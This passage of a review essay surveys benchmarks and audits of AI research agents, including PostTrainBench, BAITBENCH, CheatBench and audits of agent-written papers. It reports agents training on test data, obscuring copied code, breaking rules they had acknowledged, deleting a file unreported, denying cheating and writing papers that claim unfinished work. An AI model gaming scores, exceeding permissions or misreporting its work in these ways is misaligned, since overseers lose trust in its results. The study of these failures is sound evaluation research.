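The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight depends on how far the official versions, which the models' developers tuned, are ahead of the base models:

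weight = 1 / (official score − base score).

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. The agent therefore closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36% of the gap between the base and official models. With these weights, 36% is also the average of the shares it closed on the individual benchmarks. Those shares varied widely, with 89% for function calling and 9% for creative writing.

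Even 36% overstates what the agents achieved, because the base models scored 18.1% with no training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, so much of the agents' improvement probably came from teaching the models the format.

### What the audit found

The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the agents added later in the study. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, and eight of those 12 concerned the programming benchmark.

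In the plainest cases, agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science benchmark questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents copied test questions into data they described as synthetic. Opus 4.6 renamed some copied functions but left their logic and tests unchanged, which Rank and colleagues read as an attempt to obscure the copying. It also looked up which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.

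Some flags may reflect honest mistakes. Opus 4.6 once used a public dataset that happened to contain problems derived from the programming benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test because the public copy of the questions is labelled "train". The same agent produced one of the study's most striking successes on that benchmark, raising a small Google model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. The run kept its score, so the judge presumably found nothing wrong, but testing the model on new function-calling questions would be a more convincing check.

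Two other violations came after long stretches of failure. Kimi K2.5 could not get its fine-tuned model to produce sensible text, so it submitted the official version and wrote a code comment saying so. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use a key to OpenAI's models only for running the evaluation. Early in one run, it wrote that generating training data with the key was forbidden. Hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context.

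### Rule changes and later scores

Rank and colleagues developed the rules in response to the agents' behaviour. In early trials, one agent altered the evaluation code to raise its score and another downloaded an already tuned model, so the team rewrote the prompts and added the judge. They restricted the use of the OpenAI key when they realised that agents could use it to generate data. According to a May 2026 copy of the *PostTrainBench* website, in March the team also repeated runs of five agents that had edited the chat template, the file that sets how a conversation is laid out for the model.

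The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, with the official models still at 51.1%. The website's changelog puts Claude Opus 4.7 in first place from 24 April. It also lists some agents twice, with one entry for runs in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. The increase from 23.2% to 27.9% therefore reflects repeated runs and changed procedures as well as better agents.

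### Shortcuts planted in the data

PostTrainBench's shortcuts were already on the internet, so it is hard to know how many agents came across them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead. Its agents had to predict a target value from a table with 50 numeric columns and were told to improve a visible score. They could see the test answers but were allowed to use them only through the scoring program. A hidden dataset, in which the shortcut no longer worked, showed whether a gain was real.

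In one of the three tasks, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or one device. The target was

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where βᵀx is a pattern that the agent can learn from the columns and b is an offset specific to each source. Because the same sources appeared in the training and test data, an agent could look up a source's past values and recover b without understanding anything. The leaf laboratory would have the same problem if it photographed each plant several times and divided the pictures at random. A classifier could recognise individual plants and recall which were diseased, and it would then fail on new plants.

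In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of test rows. In the third, the labels were random, so the right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

Across seven agents, LLM judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as gaming. The rates were 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest (20.8%). Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

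These percentages depend on a strict definition of cheating. Half of the runs had no warning about shortcuts, and an agent told only to improve the visible score might reasonably use a column that identifies the source. Using such a column is good practice if a company wants predictions for its existing customers. The other half of the runs had a rule against such strategies, and their cheating rate was still 54.0%, which is better evidence of gaming.

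### Shortcuts planted around the task

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented in 2026, tests agents on multi-step tasks with tools, where they can skip a verification, infer the answer from stray information or tamper with the scoring. The rate of gaming across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Researchers who know where the shortcuts are can therefore remove most of the gaming with simple changes, but in Anthropic's April study the agents found a new trick after each correction.

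Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured much higher rates of cheating in newer agents. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and most tasks also contain a clue that leads to the answer. The agent is allowed to notice the clue. In a mathematics task, the agent must prove an open conjecture, and a background page links to an archive that supposedly contains a proof. In a biology task, it must design a protein that binds to a given target, and an old log shows where a colleague's accepted designs are stored.

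One run of the biology task shows that an agent can break a rule it has just acknowledged. After the checker rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 found the colleague's file. It wrote that it should not look at the file because copying would misrepresent its abilities, then opened it in its next action.

Cheating scores averaged over ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46%. Scores also varied widely between tasks. Even Opus 5.5 tried to read the planted proofs in 62% of its mathematics runs, though it never cheated in five other categories.

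Several CheatBench tasks cannot be solved honestly. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences, so it would reject a good original design. The CheatBench rates therefore partly measure how often agents cheat when honest work keeps failing, a temptation they probably face less often in ordinary research.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found cheating in tasks where it had not planted any bait. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity tests. The model with the highest rate was tested 475 times. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for answers. These tests concern hacking, not research, but they suggest that gaming isn't confined to tasks with planted bait.

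### Difficulty and unclear rules

Task difficulty partly explains the cheating. Models that almost never gamed the standard tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* did so more often on harder versions. In *BAITBENCH*, the gaming rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data made honest prediction easier. The worst violations in PostTrainBench also followed repeated failures.

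But the coin-flip task had the least gaming even though honest improvement was impossible there, so difficulty alone doesn't explain how often agents gamed a task. Part of the reason for the low rate is that agents often read the test labels, but the judges were instructed not to count this as gaming unless the final solution used them. The task with repeated sources is another exception. An honest method worked there, but gaming stayed common even with plenty of data because looking up the offset still gave a better score.

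Some apparent cheating comes from unclear rules. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose original prompt said the aim was to measure whether the agent could beat the best chess algorithms. No language model can do that by its own play, so using the chess engine in its environment might have seemed acceptable. When they changed the stated aim to measuring playing ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% to 15% of games and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to none, with 20 games in each condition.

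If agents cheat because they misunderstand what is allowed, a plain warning should reduce cheating. In a replication on RE-Bench, OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in all ten runs without a warning, and in three of ten runs when warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. The samples are tiny, but a difference this large would rarely occur by chance. Warnings have had very different effects on other models.

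| Test | Agent | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench replication | o3 | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| *BAITBENCH* | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| *BAITBENCH* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| *CheatBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| *CheatBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| *CheatBench* | Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
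| *CheatBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

GPT-6 Astra opened the planted proofs in 90% of runs, but in none when the prompt asked it to do its own work. This suggests that it mostly respects a rule once it is stated. The rule alone may not explain the change, since Phan and colleagues point out that a prohibition is also a hint that someone may be checking. Gemini 3.8 Flash's behaviour got slightly worse under the same reminder, so misunderstanding can't explain it.

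### Forgetting, training and imitation

Forgetting doesn't explain most of the gaming in *BAITBENCH*, though it is a plausible reason for the misuse of the OpenAI key in PostTrainBench. Prasad and colleagues asked some agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid when they logged it, so the question of validity came up throughout the run. The agents gamed the score in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it. For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method, in at least 88% of the gamed runs.

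Training can teach a model to pursue the score for its own sake. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, which makes any behaviour that raises the grade more likely. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned almost entirely through such rewards, gamed 13.9%. R1-Zero also lacked the ordinary instruction training that V3 received, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

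Højmark and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used copies of o3 saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Each copy learned that its grader preferred one behaviour and its users or developers another, and the later copies followed the grader more often. This is good evidence that training can strengthen reward-seeking, at least in one model. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues argue mathematically that habits that earn reward in many environments should spread when training is more varied, and that reward-seeking is one such habit. They predict the direction of the effect but don't estimate how often any released model cheats.

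Agents that work in groups can also learn to cheat from one another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that in one team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated even though a reviewer rejected nearly all improper solutions.

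Vaid usually planted the first violation, so these experiments measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. Cheating also spread when Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one agent found a flaw in the grader, the trick spread within 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. Shared forums, which helped agents exchange good ideas in Anthropic's April study, can spread bad ones just as fast, but they also let honest agents report cheating.

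### Whether stronger agents cheat more

Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the agent with the highest score in PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6, also had the most flags. Their data support this only weakly. Opus had 12 flags in 84 runs, three for each combination of model and benchmark. Kimi K2.5 had one run per combination and cheated on four benchmarks, so at least four of its 28 runs broke the rules. Both rates are 14%, though Kimi scored only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

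The argument makes more sense if finding a shortcut and using it are treated separately:

cheating rate = share of runs that find the shortcut × share of those that use it.

If an agent finds a shortcut in 40% of runs and uses it in half of those, it cheats in 20% of runs. A more thorough agent that finds the shortcut in 80% of runs will cheat in 40%, even if it is no more willing to cheat. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer models on the same tasks. The older models found fewer clues, as expected from weaker agents, but they also cheated less often after finding one. So the newer models were better at exploring and more willing to cheat.

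Newer models do not always cheat more. In *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 averaged a cheating rate of 48.8% over the nine categories other than sycophancy, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11%. OpenAI's rates in the British cybersecurity tests show no clear trend, at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A better harness doesn't necessarily increase gaming either. In the self-improvement experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, gaming on GPU kernels became less common as the harness improved, and most of the fall had happened by an intermediate version.

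In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for the newest models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each repeated five times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

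If each scenario has one version, 0.8% is a single run out of 125, and the lead over the two Claude models is about four runs. The difference between these models and the worst ones is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with scores. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

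Three models appear in both Gray Swan's results and *CheatBench*. Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate of the three in each test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 exceed 50% in both. This agreement suggests that the differences between developers are real. It also means that a more recent model is not automatically more honest, and that a developer's training methods probably matter more than the model's capability. The British institute also attributes cheating largely to training methods, including training meant to align the model.

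### Less cheating or better-hidden cheating

A low measured rate could mean that an agent cheats less, hides cheating better or recognises the test. Asking the agent doesn't settle which is true. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in the British tests would not admit to cheating. Reading the models' recorded reasoning also missed cases. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's reasoning included an explicit justification in 72% of gaming episodes, so a monitor that checks only for such statements would miss the other 28%.

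Evidence is more useful when the agent can't edit it. A record of the files the agent opened, kept outside its environment, shows what it read even if the agent says otherwise. *CheatBench* judges most tasks by such actions, so Opus 5.5's low cheating rate there can't come only from more careful explanations. An evaluator can also plant an answer that nobody could reach honestly. In one *CheatBench* task, the agent is asked to count the pieces of a jigsaw in a photograph, but the checker accepts only a planted eight-digit number. An agent that submits this number must have obtained it from the files.

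Hidden data can expose gaming even when the run log shows no sign of it. On the two *BAITBENCH* tasks scored by prediction error, the median difference between visible and hidden error was 1.005 for gamed solutions and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores when they classified the runs, so these figures are not an independent test of their verdicts. Honest overfitting can also produce a difference. Some shortcuts work equally well on the hidden data, as the most common answer did in Anthropic's mathematics task.

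It is harder to tell whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. Phan and colleagues correctly conclude that agents still cheat when they suspect a test, but the comparison doesn't rule out that suspicion makes them less likely to cheat. An agent usually has to find the planted shortcut before it suspects a test, so the other runs include some where the agent never found the shortcut and couldn't take it. A fairer experiment would randomly assign agents to two versions of a task with the same shortcut, one of which looks much more like a test. If the cheating rate were low only in that version, the agents would be avoiding detection.

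Evaluators should also report how often each agent found the shortcut, since an agent that overlooks it will appear honest. They also need scenarios that developers have never seen, because a model can learn to avoid a familiar kind of trap without becoming more honest elsewhere. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% needs this kind of check. *CheatBench* gave an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 47%, and running the newer model on the same tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the test.

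## Planted-fault experiments and audits of finished papers

A grader can check whether a training program is faster by rerunning and timing it. A paper is harder to check because it makes dozens of claims and no single number measures its quality. Researchers have approached the problem by building experiments in which a particular fault would leave a visible trace, and by auditing finished papers claim by claim.

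### Four faults in two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a task description into a finished paper. They invented a task so that it could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For instance, a row might be labelled "accept" if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The system has to build a classifier to predict the label. Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and generated the data, they could change one thing at a time.

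A researcher can make a method look better by testing it on easy data. To check whether AI systems do this, Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and told it to pick four. The datasets had random five-letter names and appeared in a new order each time. The only clue to difficulty was an invented best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. The control runs left these scores out. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the scores were shown, and 18% when they weren't. This preference for easy datasets isn't clearly self-serving, since a high previous score is also harder to beat. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in about 80% of runs, with or without the scores.

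Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process. Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that even a classifier that knew the hidden rule would score only 80% or 70%. A score above this ceiling would mean that something had gone wrong. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But five runs of The AI Scientist v2 beat the ceiling, four of them with accuracies of 97% to 100%. The system had tested its classifier on part of the data or on new data it had generated, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

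To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that the shape measure came out lower, then did the reverse as a control. They also swapped the order in which the prompt listed the measures. Agent Laboratory's choice of what to report depended on this order, whereas selective reporting would favour the higher score. With the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that score was lower. With the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, and in 16 it replaced both with measures of its own.

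The clearest fault was selecting experiments after the fact by their test scores. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick the most promising one. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed only the test scores. A sound selection step would ignore the test scores, so its choices wouldn't change. The AI Scientist v2 chose the top experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and never chose the bottom one. Afterwards, it chose the original top experiment 31.5% of the time and the original bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory chose the original top experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards.

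The harness causes this fault by showing test scores to the selection step. Hiding the scores would remove it, but a better model wouldn't necessarily do so. The experiment doesn't measure how much the fault inflates a published result. With five equally good methods and 10,000 test examples, luck would add only about half a percentage point to the top score, but it would add much more in a long search on a small test set.

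### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an automated auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. When a fault was rare, they inserted it by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test set and altering the logs to match. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions describing the fault to look for.

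| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would be faulty, and a person would have to recheck every flagged project. A newer model would probably do better, but no auditor can find a fault that leaves no trace in the material it receives.

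### Follow-ups to scientists' own papers

In *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An author of each original paper proposed a direction that, to their knowledge, nobody had published, and specified what a successful follow-up would have to show. For example, for a paper on calculating the forces between atoms, the new method had to be at least as accurate as the established one on tantalum, and the agent had to test it on at least one other metal. Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' requirements into detailed criteria, which the scientists then edited.

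The agents received all the requirements in advance, along with the original code and data. They had no time limit and could return to unfinished work for up to five rounds. Each submission had to satisfy three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and its numbers trace to the logs.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and required records are all present.
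- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, with access to the paper, code and logs. A criterion counted as met if at least three of the four judgements were positive. To satisfy a condition, a submission had to meet every criterion under it.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none was sufficient. The 21 that passed on integrity came from GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

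A paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the criteria on average, and an agent that met each criterion independently with that probability would meet all 18 only about two-thirds of the time. But the strict threshold doesn't explain most of the failures, because many papers had several defects, and 104 would still have failed if the threshold had been 90% of the criteria.

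| Integrity defect | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| The comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The paper presents hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

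Careless checking seems to explain many of these defects. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the run logs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted its own work after an inadequate check. Claude Fable 5, for example, built its completeness check from the list it had used to schedule its experiments. The list lacked four of the planned runs, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

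### Wrong numbers and lenient judges

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, took 211 reported results from these submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each. They found no proper support for 53. Of these, 47 were real values from the files that described something else, and only six appeared in no file. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. Other papers presented one seed's result as an average over several seeds, or credited the new method with the baseline's score.

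Such errors mislead readers as badly as invented numbers do, but they require a different check. A program that only searches the agent's files for the number would accept about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries nearby false values, such as 0.4593 in place of 0.4583, and accepts the reported number only if it fits better than all of them.

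Human annotators agreed with this program on 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted. It accepted only about a third of the properly sourced numbers, so a number it doesn't accept may well be correct. In 99 of the submissions, it accepted 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although the benchmark's judge had given both agents high marks for integrity. The judge examined only two or three criteria about numbers in each paper, so it may have missed problems outside the headline results.

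The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates on all 135 papers, about 84 would fail instead of 114. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but most papers would fail under either judge. Both judges also found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's favourable grades for its own papers probably don't reflect bias alone.

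Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists, who each read three of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goals, and the judge agreed with all of them. They made 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact. The criteria covered 75% of these, and the judge agreed with 64% of the ones they covered. For example, one scientist complained that a paper described earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, but the judge gave the same paper credit for discussing the literature. These figures don't measure how often the judge objected without good reason.

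### A community of 936 agents

Agents can also review one another's papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe the first conference to use agents as both authors and reviewers. A much larger experiment from alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, followed in November 2026. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, says that people chose the topics and supplied the hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments used language models with at most 14 billion weights, so other agents could check the results by running code.

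In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents (32%) publicly corrected their own claims before publication, but we can't tell how effective this self-correction was without knowing how many errors went uncorrected. The agents also seemed willing to report disappointing results, since only 22.6% of all the studies supported their main hypothesis.

When agents audited other studies by recomputing the headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better record than in *Into the Unknown*, possibly because the community kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. But recomputing a number from saved output can't reveal that the experiment itself was flawed.

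The agents interpreted their results less reliably. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so these abstracts claimed too much. Some agents also mistook faults in the computing system for findings. One study plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

New ideas were also scarce. The largest topic was continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without losing its old abilities. Maier reports a comparison of the agents' 125 main studies on this topic with 166 human papers from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a method that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agents'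 studies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because conferences select papers partly for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' studies that way.

In a fairer comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty, while the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on rigour. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The Gemini models also judged only the text, not the code behind it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore generalises too broadly when it describes the agents' research as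 more rigorous than human work.

### The Kosmos audit

Human experts found a similar weakness in Kosmos, which spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Mitchener and colleagues published.

| Kind of statement | Statements checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Scientific literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
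| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

The evaluators could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. This is a stricter test than checking a citation. But with only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative.

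Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations failed because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The audit also didn't assess whether Kosmos's analyses were worth doing, so a report could score 100% and still contain nothing of interest.

### Comparing the methods of review

The available methods of review differ greatly in cost, and the more expensive ones don't always catch the errors that cheaper ones miss.

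| Method | Typical cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the paper | A few cents | Overclaiming, missing controls | Faults that the paper doesn't mention |
| A language model also reads the code and logs | About half an hour of running time | Mismatches between the paper and the work | Weak arguments, unimportant questions |
| An expert reads the paper | Hours of skilled work | Poor reasoning, lack of significance | Faults that the paper doesn't mention |
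| Someone reruns the code | From seconds to the cost of the original experiment | Results that don't reproduce, leaks and shortcuts | Flawed data, wrong interpretations |
| A laboratory repeats or extends the experiment | Often weeks, plus materials | Effects that exist only in one dataset | Wrong explanations of a real effect |

The alphaXiv community's journal obtained 1,408 automated reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. In a test Maier describes, reviewers that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the problem. An author who hid a weakness could therefore get a better review than one who admitted it.

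Reading the code was more informative. When the journal's reviewers were unavailable, its agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

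Running the code can also show whether an objection matters. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from text reviews into programs and ran them on the papers' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. Text reviewers can therefore suggest useful tests even though their verdicts are unreliable. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) builds this kind of check into the research by having a model from another family rerun each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Using another family should help, because agents built on the same models shared blind spots in the alphaXiv experiment.

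Rerunning an experiment from the beginning can take a long time. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent took about 14 hours on average to produce a submission, and the evaluation took about 28 minutes. A practical compromise is to recompute every important number from saved outputs and repeat only the experiments the conclusion depends on.

Expert time is probably the scarcest resource. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, checking the 83 Kosmos statements about data and literature one by one would take about 117 hours. Experts reviewing a paper usually spend far less time and read only the text, so their approval is weaker evidence than the Kosmos audit.

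Conference acceptance also depends on who chose which papers to submit. A workshop accepted one of three papers written by The AI Scientist v2, but *XScientist* (2026) points out that people had selected those three, so one in three is not an unbiased success rate.

Laboratory work can answer questions that no analysis of existing data can. Kosmos examined chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. Its main findings closely matched the original researchers' analysis. But the data showed how much of each chemical was present at a single moment, not how fast the brain made and used it, so Kosmos could not rule out new production. An expert noticed this limitation by thinking about the method, but settling the question would take another experiment. For the original experiment,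 researchers injected mice with a virus, waited at least three weeks and analysed their brains with a mass spectrometer.

Laboratory work is slow, so someone has to choose which findings to test. Luo and colleagues describe Robin, a system for finding possible drugs. Human researchers test its hypotheses in the laboratory, and the results guide the next round. In a protein-design competition that Torres mentions, the organisers used an AI prompt to select the designs for laboratory testing. If such a selection is poor, the best candidates may never be tested, even if the laboratory results for the others are accurate.

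### Research that people can't judge reliably

All of these methods eventually depend on someone's judgement about what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is most dangerous where this judgement is unreliable. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing an experiment's code is crisp, while deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy.

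Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with alignment research. Nobody can observe in advance how a system will behave after its release, so researchers have to combine indirect evidence, such as tests of its behaviour or experiments on weaker models, into an overall judgement of safety. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this judgement can be wrong even if each piece of evidence is correct, because the pieces may be correlated in ways nobody has accounted for.

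Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If they all share the same weakness, the chance is 20%. An agent that wrongly treated the tests as independent would make the system look much safer than the tests justify, even if it reported all five results accurately.

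People make such mistakes too, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to notice if its training rewarded it for satisfying reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, and that developers might release a dangerous system as a result.

The audits support one part of this argument, that agents do worse on fuzzy tasks. Kosmos had its highest error rate in its interpretations, and the judge in *Into the Unknown* agreed least with scientists about quality and impact. But people noticed these errors, so the audits don't show that the most dangerous mistakes would escape expert review.

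Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives a reason for more optimism. Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith accepts that some other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. A reader commenting on the essay is more pessimistic, arguing that work that makes AI more capable eventually faces objective tests such as revenue, and developers can recover from a failed attempt, whereas judgements about alignment depend on people who may be wrong.

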